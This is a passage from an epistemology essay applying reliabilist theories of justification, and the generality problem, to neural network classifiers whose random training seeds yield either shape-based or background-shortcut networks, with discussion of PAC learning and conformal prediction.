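With fresh data, the developers would gather a new set of photographs for each run. Some sets might include a few cows on beaches, which would make grass a less successful shortcut and could push the share of sound-feature networks above 30%. How often this would happen depends on where the photographs come from. If they all come from the same dairy farm, fresh data may change very little. So "the procedure with fresh data" is an incomplete description until someone specifies the source.

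### Probably approximately correct learning

Computer scientists have a standard way of distinguishing a classifier's quality from the quality of the process that produced it. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced this framework, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

Its modern form, which Servedio (2025) sets out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, has two parameters. A learning algorithm receives examples drawn at random from some distribution, each with its correct label, and outputs a classifier. Epsilon (ε) is the largest acceptable error rate for that classifier on further examples from the same distribution. Delta (δ) is the largest acceptable chance that training yields a classifier with a higher error rate. In the notation used so far, with *D* for the training data, *w* for the trained weights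 and *x* for a new example, the requirement is

Pr over *D* [ error(*w*) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

error(*w*) = Pr over *x* [ *f*(*w*, *x*) is the wrong label ].

Epsilon (ε) limits the errors in one row of the table, which is the "approximately correct" part. Delta (δ) limits the share of rows that exceed that limit, which is the "probably" part. Given enough examples, a PAC learner must meet both limits for any ε and δ above zero and for any distribution, provided that the true labels follow some rule in a class specified in advance.

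Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, explain why the definition needs both kinds of tolerance. Some bizarre examples may turn up so rarely that no learner can be expected to classify them correctly. Even an excellent learner may also receive a very unrepresentative set of examples, and its classifier may then understandably be very inaccurate.

Valiant illustrated this with an urn of marbles. Someone who knows that there are at most *S* types of marble draws a random sample, hoping that the types she misses make up less than 1% of the urn. No sample size guarantees this, because she might keep drawing the same few types, but a large enough sample succeeds with a probability above 99%. By Valiant's formula, 2*h*(*S* + ln *h*) draws are enough, where 1/*h* is the limit on both the share she misses and the chance of failure. With *S* = 10 and *h*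 = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. Valiant used one parameter for both limits for brevity, and noted that two would be more precise.

For simple learners, the effects of ε and δ are easy to calculate. Suppose that an algorithm chooses from a finite set of *N* possible classifiers and always finds one that fits all the training examples. A classifier with an error rate above ε has a chance below 1 − ε of fitting any one example, so its chance of fitting all *m* examples is less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). The chance that any bad classifier in the set survives is then at most *N* times that. Setting this equal to δ gives the number of examples that is enough:

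*m* = (1/ε) × (ln *N* + ln(1/δ))

With 1,000 possible classifiers, an ε of 5% and a δ of 1%, the algorithm needs 231 examples. Making δ ten times smaller raises the number to only 277, while making ε ten times smaller raises it to 2,303. In this setting, making bad runs rarer takes far fewer extra examples than making good runs more accurate.

The two parameters also set a minimum for the average of the whole table. At least a share 1 − δ of the rows have an average of at least 1 − ε, and the others can't fall below zero, so the procedure's reliability is at least (1 − δ) × (1 − ε). For an ε of 5% and a δ of 1%, that is about 94%. But an average of 94% doesn't guarantee those values of ε and δ, because a procedure can have that average without a single run reaching 95%.

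In the cow example, the parameters give results that depend on the distribution of photographs. If the training photographs had the same mix as the ones people later submit, and the networks turned out as before, the error rates would be 2% for sound-feature networks and 11.6% for shortcut networks. Then 70% of runs would fail with ε at 5%, and none would fail with ε at 12%. But the training photographs in the example are all typical, and every run has an error rate of 2% on those, so every run meets an ε of 2%. The guarantee doesn't cover the beach photograph. Servedio compares this situation to that of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

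### Where the seed comes in

Valiant's randomness is over samples of data. PAC learning therefore corresponds most closely to the training procedure with fresh data, but it is easy to add the seed. Pitt and Valiant's definition already allows a "possibly randomized" learning algorithm, and Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture notes, takes the probability over both the choice of data and the algorithm's internal randomness. With *s* for the seed, the requirement becomes

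Pr over *D* and *s* [ error(*A*(*D*, *s*)) > ε ] ≤ δ.

This limits the chance of failure from either source without separating them. Evaluating the procedure with fixed data requires the chance of failure over seeds for the data set the developers used. The average of that chance over all data sets is at most δ. If δ is 1%, at most one data set in ten can have a failure rate of 10% or more across seeds, since otherwise the average would exceed 1%. The developers' data set could still be one with such a high failure rate.

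A similar problem arises for the trained network. Grote and colleagues emphasise that guarantees of this sort hold only before anyone samples the data, and that afterwards "anything might happen". Once the developers have their data and their seed, the network either has an error rate below ε or it doesn't. The value 1 − δ is a property of the procedure, not the probability that this label is right, and it would be the same if this run had gone badly.

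People sometimes want to evaluate the training procedure. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a preference for simple classes of classifiers with an argument that assumes a learning method is better justified if it has stronger guarantees of learnability. "Method" here means whatever turns data into a classifier. This is a respectable precedent for the training-procedure view, but it addresses a different question. A justified way of producing classifiers can still produce a bad one, and the beliefs someone forms by using that classifier might then be unjustified.

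*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) shows that reliability averaged over training runs can differ greatly from the reliability of a particular run. The paper studies methods that output a range of values instead of a single guess, such as a likely range for a house's price. The usual guarantee is that the range contains the true value at least, say, 90% of the time, averaged over both training sets and test cases. This guarantee would hold even if nine training sets in ten gave ranges that always contained the true value and the tenth gave ranges that never did.

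For two well-known methods, Bian and Barber prove that some learning algorithm comes close to the extreme case when the training set is large, unless one makes further assumptions. Split conformal prediction avoids this problem. It sets some labelled examples aside, measures the trained model's errors on them, and uses those errors to decide how wide the ranges should be. With 1,000 examples set aside and a target of 90%, there is a 99% chance that the trained model's ranges miss the true value less than 14.8% of the time. This also holds for learning algorithms with a random seed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an exact formula, under some extra conditions, for how the success rate varies between training sets.

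A guarantee for a single column is harder to get. Bian and Barber cite earlier proofs that, when inputs vary continuously and never recur exactly, no method can guarantee a success rate for a particular input without further assumptions. These results concern ranges rather than labels, so they don't carry over directly to the cow classifier. But the difficulty is much the same, since nobody can estimate how runs do on one photograph from how they do on average.

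For deep networks, the classical guarantees are usually too weak to be useful. They depend on limiting the capacity of the set of possible classifiers, which is roughly how many different patterns of labels the set can fit. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. Sutherland proves that if the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension, then for every learning algorithm there is some distribution on which at least one run in seven has an error rate above 12.5%. She also warns that this is a worst case, which may have little to do with problems in practice. Grote and colleagues point out that a deep network can fit pure noise in training and then fail on new examples, so success in training is little evidence of reliability. A fresh test set still gives a good estimate of one network's accuracy, provided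 nobody used it to choose the network.

PAC learning also offers a way to reduce δ, and using it affects what counts as the procedure. Servedio explains that if a learning algorithm succeeds in only some of its runs, one can run it repeatedly and use a small number of fresh labelled examples to pick the best classifier. This works even if only 1% of runs succeed, though it then takes many runs. In the cow example, 13 runs give a 99% chance of at least one sound-feature network. The developers would need labelled photographs of animals in odd places to identify it, because every network does equally well on photographs of animals in typical places.

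Suppose the developers have such photographs and always pick a sound-feature network when there is one. The procedure now consists of 13 runs and a selection, and its reliability rises from 91.3% to 97.9% overall and from 30.8% to 97.1% on atypical photographs. The network they keep could have the same weights as one they might have got from a single run. Yet on the training-procedure view, its label for the cow on the beach comes from a far more reliable method, because the developers also trained twelve other networks, which they deleted and which never processed the photograph.

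## Which process type do answers to the generality problem select?

The method that labelled the cow on the beach is 98% or 30.8% reliable, depending on which other labels count as products of the same method. Philosophers have proposed several general rules for deciding which labels count, nearly all with human believers in mind. In the cow example, most of these rules select neither the one trained network nor the whole training procedure. For the network's own belief, they tend to select something like labelling animals by shape, which many networks from the procedure might do. For the user's belief, they tend to select something like trusting the app, whichever network it is running.

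### What a rule has to achieve

Conee and Feldman argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that reliabilism has no implications for any particular belief until someone specifies which process type counts. They compare reliabilism without this specification to the theory that the "suitable type" of horse wins races. That theory is empty if the theorist works out what made a horse suitable only after it wins.

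Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must be principled, which rules out choosing types case by case to get the desired verdicts. The types it selects must have a reliability that plausibly matches how justified the resulting beliefs are. And it must stay true to the spirit of reliabilism, so the types' descriptions can't include an epistemic verdict. A theory with only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might give good results, but evidence rather than reliability would explain which beliefs are justified.

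These conditions exclude choosing the method case by case, such as counting the trained network as the method when it relies on shape but the training procedure when the network relies on grass. They also exclude describing the method as "labels from a properly trained network" if "properly" just means "well enough to justify belief".

A type can also be too narrow or too broad. Feldman calls excessive narrowness the single case problem, which Goldman had already noticed. "This network labelling this photograph" is too narrow however often someone repeats the episode, because the label is then always right or always wrong. A type that is too broad, such as "labels from image classifiers", has the no distinction problem because it groups together beliefs that are obviously not equally justified.

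Requiring the type to be one that really operates in the believer doesn't single out one type. William Alston suggested that each belief comes from exactly one psychologically real function from inputs to beliefs. Conee and Feldman reply with the example of a pot of water boiling at sea level. One function gives the boiling point of water at that pressure. A broader one also takes the pressure as an input, and a still broader one adds the type of liquid. All three correctly describe what happened in the pot.

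Several functions likewise describe how the beach label came about. One is *f*(*w*, *x*) with the weights *w* fixed, so that only the photograph *x* varies. Another lets the weights vary too, as the broader boiling function does with pressure. A third starts from the seed. All of these descriptions are correct, so examining the computation more closely won't reveal which function is the method.

### Typing by evidence

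According to Lyons in *Algorithm and Parameters*, Juan Comesaña's rule is that the relevant type for a belief that *p* based on evidence *e* is believing that *p* on the basis of *e*.

The rule gives the tourist and the zoologist different methods. The tourist believes whatever the app displays, so the tourist's evidence is that the app displays "cow". Retraining the network every month doesn't change this evidence, so the tourist's type covers labels from every network the app uses. The zoologist's evidence includes the results of her own tests, so her type covers only labels from networks that passed those tests.

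If the users can also see the photograph, their evidence includes the beach, and this has a surprising effect. Suppose that half of the beach photographs show cows and half show other animals that don't belong there. As before, 30% of runs produce sound-feature networks, which label 98% of the cows correctly, while shortcut networks label 2% of them correctly. Both kinds label 1% of the other animals "cow". We can then ask how often the label "cow" is right when a network gives it to a beach photograph:

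| Source of the label | How often "cow" is right |
|---|---|
| Sound-feature networks | 99.0% |
| Shortcut networks | 66.7% |
| Training procedure | 96.9% |

Under Comesaña's rule, the procedure scores almost as well as the sound-feature networks. Shortcut networks fail on beaches by outputting labels such as "seal", and those errors belong to a different type, believing that the animal is a seal. The choice between the network and the procedure is therefore nearly irrelevant for the belief that the animal is a cow. It would matter more in a field, because shortcut networks would label horses "cow" too, and those errors would count against the cow belief.

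It is less clear what the network's own evidence would be. If it is the feature the network responds to, the type is believing that something is a cow on the basis of its shape. All the sound-feature networks use this method, and no pure shortcut network does. If the evidence is the whole image, the type is so narrow that the single case problem returns.

Lyons objects that this kind of typing ignores how the believer gets from the evidence to the belief. An example that Conee and Feldman aimed at a different rule illustrates the problem. Smith and Jones both see the notches on the edge of an elm leaf and conclude that the tree is an elm. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones counts the notches, divides by six to get the tree's "number", and believes for no reason that nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves like this, the type is perfectly reliable for both. A network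 might likewise respond to a cow's outline through an odd calculation that gives absurd results for every other animal.

Mathematical beliefs raise a further problem. Conee and Feldman point out that a type which leads only to one necessary truth can't produce an error. If a language model guesses that 7 × 8 is 56, the type "believing that 7 × 8 is 56 on the basis of the question" is perfectly reliable. It is just as reliable across all seeds, including those whose networks usually answer 54, because those wrong answers again belong to a different type.

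### Whether the seed splits the procedure

Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, explain that James Beebe's rule for selecting a process type has two steps. The first requires all members of a type to solve the same information-processing problem, use the same algorithm and share the same cognitive architecture, meaning a believer's complete set of fundamental cognitive capacities rather than the layout of a neural network. The second divides that type according to whatever affects its reliability.

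Many types will meet this condition, so Beebe then looks for statistically relevant factors. A factor *F* is statistically relevant to a type *T* if

Pr(true belief | *T* and *F*) ≠ Pr(true belief | *T*).

A process type is homogeneous if no factor divides it into narrower types whose beliefs differ in how likely they are to be true. The relevant type for a belief is the broadest homogeneous type to which it belongs. For example, the type for a visual belief formed in good light includes the lighting, because good light makes such beliefs more likely to be true, but it leaves out the day of the week, which presumably makes no difference.

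The seed is relevant in the cow example because it determines which kind of network the developers get. The table starts from the procedure and applies the two factors that affect reliability in the example: the kind of network and the animal's surroundings.

| Type | Reliability | Factor that divides it further |
|---|---|---|
| Training procedure, all photographs | 91.3% | Kind of network |
| Training procedure, atypical photographs | 30.8% | Kind of network |
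| Shortcut networks, all photographs | 88.4% | Surroundings |
| Training procedure, typical photographs | 98% | None |
| Sound-feature networks, all photographs | 98% | None |

The beach label belongs to the type in the last row. This type is narrower than the training procedure, because it excludes about 70% of the seeds, but much broader than one trained network. If "same algorithm" means relying on the same features, Beebe's first step separates the two kinds of network before any statistics are considered.

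A label that a sound-feature network gives to a cow in a meadow belongs to both of the last two types. Neither type contains the other, so there is no single broadest type. Dutant and Olsson construct an abstract counterexample with the same structure. But the tie seems harmless here, because both types contain the labels that sound-feature networks give to typical photographs. A homogeneous type must have the same reliability as its parts, so two homogeneous types that overlap must be equally reliable.

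Their main objection, which is much more damaging, is that requiring homogeneous types makes a belief justified exactly when it is true. Suppose that a type contains some true beliefs and some false ones. The subtype containing only the true ones is 100% reliable and the whole type is not, so the whole type is not homogeneous. The same argument rules out every mixed type, leaving only types that are perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. A shortcut network's correct label for a cow on grass would therefore be justified, and a sound-feature network's rare mistake would not.

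Ignoring small differences in reliability doesn't prevent the collapse. Suppose a factor counts only if it changes reliability by at least 20 percentage points. In any mixed type, either the true beliefs or the false ones form a subtype whose reliability differs from that of the whole type by at least 50 points. A rule that counts only factors that move reliability across the threshold for justification collapses in a similar way.

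Beebe's rule draws on Wesley Salmon's work on probability, which offers a better repair. Salmon excluded subtypes that can be identified only by referring to the outcome, such as "the cases in which the belief was true". This blocks the proof, but it may not save the rule for networks. A seed and a photograph are fixed before the network produces a label, and together with the low-level behaviour of the hardware, they determine the label. The subtype "seed 17 with this photograph" doesn't refer to the outcome, yet its reliability is either 0% or 100% if the hardware behaves consistently. The splitting could therefore continue down to single cases without violating Salmon's restriction.

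Dutant and Olsson also object to the repaired rule with the example of a man who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. Being near maples makes his beliefs much more likely to be true, so the rule makes "near maples" part of his method, and his beliefs may then count as justified. A similar problem arises when a dairy farmer uses a shortcut network. Nearly every animal in his fields is a cow, so including "used on a dairy farm" in the method would make the network's labels highly reliable, even though it can't tell a cow from a horse.

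Another proposal is to allow only natural kinds, meaning kinds that appear in scientific laws. For networks, this might stop the division into ever narrower process types at about the right place. No science has laws about a particular random seed, but researchers might find laws about networks that rely on shape. However, different sciences classify things differently, and it isn't obvious whose kinds should count. A hardware engineer and a researcher who studies learned features would probably sort the same runs into different groups.

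### Learned weights, algorithms and parameters

Lyons leaves most of the sorting of belief-forming processes into types to cognitive psychology. On his rule, two episodes of belief formation belong to the same process type if they use the same algorithm with the same parameter values.

An algorithm is a step-by-step way of computing a function. Different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, people can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a table, by repeated addition, or by the digit-by-digit method they learned at school. A parameter is a psychological variable that affects processing systematically over a wide range of inputs, so that psychological laws describe its effects. Lyons's examples include attention, mood, the contrast of the image on the retina, and how much weight the visual system gives to each cue in estimating depth.

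Machine learning researchers also call a network's weights its parameters, but the weights may or may not be parameters in Lyons's sense. He doesn't discuss trained networks, so we have to apply his definitions to them to find out.

Lyons wants a complete description of the algorithm, down to the steps that the hardware carries out directly. In a network, those steps include multiplying by particular numbers, so the weights are arguably part of the algorithm. Each set of weights would then be its own algorithm, and no method could extend beyond one trained network. But changing the last bit of one weight in a trained network would also create a new algorithm, even if the network still gave exactly the same labels. Psychologists don't draw such fine distinctions. They often attribute the same process to many people, although no two people have identical brains.

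Describing every network with the same layout as running one algorithm (multiply, add, and pass the result to the next layer) is true but too coarse to be useful. It is like treating all the programs on a computer as one algorithm because they use the same chip. A psychologist would want to know which features the network detects and how it combines them.

Individual weights aren't parameters in Lyons's sense either. It is hard to imagine a law about what happens when the 4,812th weight increases, since the weight in that position may have a different role after another training run. But many weights together determine how much a network relies on the background rather than the animal's shape, and this reliance looks much like the cue weighting that Lyons counts as a parameter. It affects labels across a wide range of photographs, and researchers could measure it by pasting the same cow onto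 different backgrounds. It is less certain whether it appears in any laws.

A network's learned weights together help determine both the algorithm and its parameters, but no individual weight is either one. Two networks with different weights can run the same algorithm with the same parameter values, just as two people with different brains can.

A sound-feature network and a shortcut network can't belong to the same type, but they might differ either in their algorithms or in how they weight cues. By Lyons's test, dog recognition and cat recognition use the same algorithm if no brain damage could remove the first without also removing the second. Researchers could try this test on a network by switching off parts of it. If that removed the labels based on grass but left those based on shape, the network would have two algorithms. Among the 100 copies of BERT, the wide spread of scores suggests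 that cue weighting varies by degree, but the separate basins suggest different algorithms.

For the beach label, Lyons's rule selects something like identifying an animal by its shape, with a certain degree of reliance on background and a certain image quality. Any network with the same algorithm and parameter values uses this method, even if it had a different seed or training procedure.

In the simplified example this method is 98% reliable, so Lyons's rule gives the same result as the fixed-network view. Their results differ for the network from the previous section that relied on shape for large, clear animals and on the background for the rest, because under Lyons's rule the result for each label depends on the computation that produced it.

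The rule doesn't divide a process further just because it works better in some cases than others. Lyons imagines someone who "multiplies" numbers by adding them. This gives the right answer for 2 × 2, but the belief is unjustified because the process is unreliable for other numbers. He also accepts that a birdwatcher who uses a single algorithm for all species is equally justified in her beliefs about each, even if the algorithm is better at some species than others. If a shortcut network uses one process throughout, its correct "cow" in the meadow and its incorrect "seal" on the beach are equally justified too.

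The seed itself isn't a parameter, because no law describes what a particular seed does to processing. This doesn't show that training lies outside the process, since Lyons sets aside the question of how far back in time a process goes.

For the user's belief, the network is again part of the environment, because Lyons assumes later in his paper, much as Goldman did, that processes are internal to the believer. The tourist's trust in apps would probably be a parameter. Lyons's rule would therefore give her a definite process, but it would not settle whether other seeds count. They would count if the relevant environment included the networks the app could have been running. Lyons treats the choice of environment as a separate problem, and reliabilists disagree about it.

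### How people describe the process

Another approach starts from the way people ordinarily talk. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, argues that people generally agree on how to classify a belief-forming process, even when nobody has suggested a classification. He draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on everyday categories. People shown a kitchen chair tend to call it a chair, because "furniture" conveys too little and "kitchen chair" adds almost nothing useful. Olsson expects "seeing" to be the natural middle level for belief-forming processes, between "perceiving" and "seeing clearly".

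Martin Jönsson has also worked on this approach. Lyons cites his finding that people usually sort processes into broad types such as seeing, hearing, remembering and having a hunch.

If someone asked how the tourist knew that the animal was a cow, the natural answer would be that she asked an app. Few people would mention the network's weights, and even fewer would mention random seeds. People also tend to treat an app as the same app after an update, so the ordinary type is broader than one trained network. It isn't quite the training procedure either, because it covers the networks that users actually get and doesn't obviously include networks that nobody trained.

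Olsson's special version of the rule for people who care only about reliability selects the most inclusive type that they regard as either reliable or unreliable, so the type depends on their beliefs. A tourist who thinks that animal apps are reliable can use the type "asking an animal app". Developers who know about shortcut networks may have no opinion about the reliability of animal apps in general, and may have to use a narrower type, "asking an app that passed a beach test". Olsson's approach works best where people share a way of classifying things, and they may not yet share one for neural networks.

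Olsson suggests an experiment that could help to find out. Two groups of people watch the same short films of someone forming a belief. One group decides whether the belief is justified, and the other decides whether the person formed it in a reliable way. Olsson predicts that the groups' answers will match. With films about the cow app, the experimenters could tell half of each group that most other seeds would have produced a shortcut network. If this changed the answers, people would be treating the seed as relevant without needing any theory of process types.

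Olsson sets out to answer Goldman's objection that the verdict on a process's reliability keeps changing as the description becomes more specific. Seeing is reliable, seeing something partly hidden is not, and seeing something with only an unimportant part hidden is reliable again. The same can happen with the app. Asking it is reliable, asking it about an animal in an odd place isn't, and asking a copy that someone has tested on odd places is.

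Lyons objects, more fundamentally, that Olsson and Jönsson explain what leads people to call a belief justified, which may be very different from what makes it justified. Most people have never heard of random seeds, so their failure to mention seeds is weak evidence that seeds don't matter to justification.

Mark Heller doubts that there is a fixed rule for selecting the process type. According to Conee and Feldman, he argues that people use the word "reliable" without difficulty because the context supplies the type. Conee and Feldman give the example of a man who says he can start his old car by rolling it downhill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key. If he then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which process he means.

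On Heller's view, the method behind the beach label could be the trained network in one conversation and the training procedure in another. If developers are comparing two training procedures, "that's a reliable way to label animals" might be about the procedure. If the zoologist says the same thing while holding her phone, it is probably about the network she tested. One statement could be true and the other false without the speakers really disagreeing.

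Conee and Feldman object that most conversations don't supply a process type. Someone who says "she knows that it's a cow" may not be thinking about processes at all. Speakers can also be wrong about the process. In Conee and Feldman's example, Jones sees Smith catch a brief glimpse of a bird in poor light and judges that Smith can't know its species, but Smith recognised the bird by its song. People could easily make this mistake about networks. Developers may assume that their network recognises cows by shape when it relies on grass, and the context can't make shape recognition the process it used.

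### Treating the AI system as one process

Stefan Buijsman has considered how most of these rules apply to people who rely on AI. His typical user sees an output, such as "this image contains a dog", and believes it without seeing the image or knowing much about the system. Buijsman says that the process is comparatively easy to individuate in such cases, since the user believes whatever the AI system outputs.

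His argument begins with a problem about reliability. Practically every image classifier is unreliable across the full range of possible images, which includes meaningless static and familiar objects in strange positions. Yet people can surely form justified beliefs by relying on a good classifier. One solution would be to narrow the process type, for example to classifying ordinary photographs.

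Buijsman argues that the existing rules don't support a narrower type. Comesaña's rule gives a broad type because the user's evidence is always that the system gave a certain output. Olsson and Jönsson's approach also gives a broad type, since people would say that the user believed the AI. Lyons's rule does the same because the user goes through the same mental steps whatever the image was. Beebe's rule does give narrower types, but the rule collapses. Buijsman therefore keeps the broad type and measures its reliability over the local range described earlier, which he also limits to beliefs with similar content.

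This works well enough if "the system" is one trained network. But his reasons for grouping all the inputs together also support grouping networks from different seeds. A user who sees only the output has the same evidence, goes through the same mental steps and would give the same description whichever network produced it. By that reasoning, the type should include outputs from any network the app might have been running. "The AI system" could mean the weights, the app or the product of a certain training procedure, and the difference matters only when seeds vary.

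Buijsman could reply that the system is part of the process and that it runs the same algorithm every time. This reply would exclude other networks only if networks with different weights always ran different algorithms, and the discussion of Lyons gave reasons to doubt that they do.

He could also let the type include many networks and limit the range of seeds, as he does with inputs. This is fairly natural for photographs, since a slightly darker picture of a cow is more similar to the original than a picture of a bus is. But seeds aren't ordered by similarity, so seed 17 is no more similar to seed 18 than to seed 5,000. Comparing the initial weights doesn't help much either, because Summers and Dinneen found that training amplifies even the smallest difference between them. If whether a network learns to use shape or grass is equally unstable, even a tiny range of similar starting weights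 will produce both sound-feature and shortcut networks in roughly the usual proportions.

Comparing finished networks by their behaviour would give a more useful measure of similarity. The networks most similar to a sound-feature network would mostly be other sound-feature networks, and the beach label would look reliable. But this comes close to choosing the range because the network does well over it, and Buijsman says the range must not depend on whether the process is reliable there.

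Buijsman also requires that a process's local reliability not be accidental, although he leaves a full account of this for later work. Training usually helps meet this requirement because it fits the network to the kind of input people then use it on. In the cow example, though, the training photographs did not particularly fit the network to beach scenes. So even if the method is this one trained network, which is 98% reliable on animals in odd places, his requirement may make the seed relevant again.

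## Does the process include how the network was trained?

The process by which a network labels a photograph could begin when the photograph arrives or much earlier, when the developers drew the random seed for training. Lyons calls the question of how far back a process goes "vertical" individuation. He separates it from "horizontal" individuation, the question of which beliefs share a process, which he answers with algorithms and parameters. He leaves open whether an acquired process must have been acquired in a reliable way. For a network, the question is whether the training procedure must be reliable too. The best reasons for saying yes come from theories that judge training in addition to the method, without counting it as part of the method.

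### Several processes, one belief

Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, describes a journey from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York. His last step completes a walk from the subway station, a trip by public transit from the airport, and the whole journey from Michigan. If he finds his way around Manhattan easily but often gets to the airport late, the walk is a reliable process but the whole journey isn't. We can't say whether a reliable process brought him to the apartment until we specify where the process began.

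Beliefs raise the same difficulty. The ordinary generality problem arises because each episode of forming a belief belongs to many types. Even a perfect rule for sorting episodes into types would not solve Weatherson's version, which arises because several episodes of different lengths end in the same belief.

For the cow on the beach, the shortest candidate for the process runs from the photograph to the label, and a much longer one starts when the random seed is drawn. On atypical photographs, the process is 98% reliable if it starts with the finished sound-feature network and 30.8% reliable if it starts with the seed. It could also start in between. For example, the process behind a fine-tuned BERT's answer could start with fine-tuning or with BERT's original training, and the seed matters at both stages. Anyone who thinks training is part of the process has to say at which stage the process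 starts.

Weatherson considers whether a good choice of type could make the short and long processes agree. Suppose he hears an astrologer predict that Napoleon Bonaparte will win the 2013 US presidential election, believes it, and deduces that there will be a US presidential election in 2013. The deduction looks reliable by itself, but he suggests that its type is really "believing obvious consequences of a belief that an unreliable process formed", which is unreliable. Conversely, scientists sometimes use mathematics that nobody can make rigorous. Such a step looks bad by itself, but it may be reliable when it follows the norms of a successful science.

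A defender of the training-procedure view could likewise claim that the beach label's type is "labelling with weights from an unreliable procedure". But a set of weights has its own success rate, which anyone can measure without knowing the seed or the training data. This weakens the comparison with a single belief, which is either true or false. To say how often beliefs like the one about Napoleon are true, we need to know where they come from.

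Redescribing the last step doesn't always work. In Weatherson's hardest case, a woman trusts a reliable device without knowing that it is reliable. She reads its display, believes what it shows, and concludes that the device was right this time. Each step looks reliable, but overall she is checking the device by trusting it. If a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produces it and unjustified whenever an unreliable one does, her conclusion is both. To escape the contradiction, a reliabilist would have to find something wrong with her last step, an ordinary deduction from beliefs she formed reliably. The fault would also have to affect the conclusion that either the device was right or it will snow tomorrow. Weatherson thinks such a fault would be very hard to find, though he doesn't claim it's impossible.

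### The history of a belief

Goldman's original theory already makes a belief's justification depend on its history. He contrasts it with "current time-slice" theories, on which justification depends only on what is true of the believer at the time. On his theory, someone who learned a fact years ago from excellent evidence, and has since forgotten the evidence, can still be justified in believing it, because she formed the belief well and memory preserved it.

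The theory's standard for a process depends on whether the process takes beliefs as inputs. Perception doesn't, so it has to yield mostly true beliefs. Reasoning and memory start from earlier beliefs, so they only have to yield mostly true beliefs when those earlier beliefs are true, which Goldman calls conditional reliability. The earlier beliefs must also be justified, so the processes that produced them must meet these standards too, and so on back to processes that took no beliefs as inputs.

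Goldman also describes a weaker standard, terminal-phase reliabilism, which requires only the final phase of the process to be sound. Someone who reasons impeccably to a new conclusion from a set of beliefs, some of them unjustified, meets this standard. Goldman admits that it is tempting to call the person justified, but he thinks this kind of justification is less closely related to knowledge, which requires at least one entire history of the belief to be sound.

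The history that matters in Goldman's theory is the history of a belief, a chain of operations that each led from one state of the believer to the next. Training an image classifier isn't part of that history, because it builds the mechanism that carries out the operations and doesn't give the classifier an earlier belief from which it infers that this animal is a cow. Similarly, a person's belief that there is a tree outside has a history of perhaps a second, although her visual system took years to develop. The fixed-network view therefore differs from terminal-phase reliabilism, although it resembles it in examining only what happens after the photograph arrives and leaving out the lucky draw of the seed, which can look like an unsound earlier phase. The facts that a language model picks up in training may be different, because training could be how it came to believe them.

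Weatherson's problem also arises within a single chain of this sort. In a footnote, Goldman concedes that a series of fairly reliable processes can be extremely unreliable as a whole. If ten independent steps are each right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. Under his principles, the final belief would still be justified. He replies that the everyday notion of justification developed without anyone noticing this, and that a theory with other aims could adopt stricter principles.

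### How a believer acquires a method

Goldman added a further level of assessment in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986). According to Rabinowitz (2005), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, the book separates basic cognitive processes from methods, which include algorithms, heuristics, skills and techniques. A belief that depends on a method is fully justified only if the believer acquired the method through a suitable second-order process, Goldman's term for a process of acquiring new methods. Alston, in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, notes that the distinction between processes and methods roughly matches the one between native and acquired abilities, though Goldman says little about how to draw it.

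Rabinowitz gives an example that helps explain why acquisition might matter. A student called Henry copies from a friend's notes that the area of a circle is πr², and he can even recite the proof. If the notes had said that electrons have a positive charge, he would have copied that just as readily. Rabinowitz's point is that a belief can be unjustified even when there is ample evidence for it, but the same worry applies to methods. If Henry uses the formula to calculate the areas of dozens of round tables, he will get the right answers, but he would have used a wrong formula with the same confidence.

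Very little of a neural network's ability is native. The architecture is there from the start, but the weights come from training, so a network's reliance on shape is a method and training is the second-order process. The method behind the beach label is 98% reliable. It is less obvious how to score the training, and Rabinowitz reports that Goldman offered several criteria without choosing among them. Rabinowitz adopts the simplest, which counts a second-order process as reliable if its methods yield more true beliefs than false ones. One could also require that most of its methods be reliable enough by themselves. With 95% as the threshold for a reliable method, the procedure from the cow example scores as follows:

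| Test of the training procedure | All photographs | Atypical photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its networks' labels that are right | 91.3% | 30.8% |
| Share of its networks that are at least 95% reliable | 30% | 30% |

If the procedure must score above one half to pass, it passes only when we pool the labels that all its networks give to all photographs. It fails by the other three measures. By those measures, the sound-feature network acquired a good method in a bad way, so its label for the cow on the beach is not fully justified.

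Assessing at two levels avoids an awkward consequence of the training-procedure view, which gives a shortcut network credit for other networks that rely on shape. Each network's own method has to pass, however good its training procedure was, and a bad procedure can still count against a good network. The two levels also explain the mixed impression that the beach label gives, since the network is good at this task but became good at it by luck.

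For a person who uses the network, the second-order process is how she came to trust it. Suppose every available app contains a network from the same training procedure, and a network's errors on different photographs are independent. A tourist who installs an app at random will get the right label for an average of 30.8% of atypical photographs. A zoologist installs an app only if it labels one atypical test photograph correctly. About 95% of the networks that pass this test are sound-feature networks, and her apps will correctly label an average of 93.6% of further atypical photographs. If she requires correct labels on two test photographs, this average rises to 97.9%. Only the zoologist acquires her method reliably, even if she and the tourist end up with the same network.

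### Whether learning has a reliability of its own

Goldman expected cognitive science to identify the basic processes that fix people's beliefs, so that epistemologists could then judge their reliability. In a reply, *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, Hatfield (1986) doubts that anyone can assess learning in this way. He argues that what a person has learned matters more than these basic processes. Perception may show her the shape and colour of a chair, but to believe that it is a chair, she needs the concept of a chair, which she has learned.

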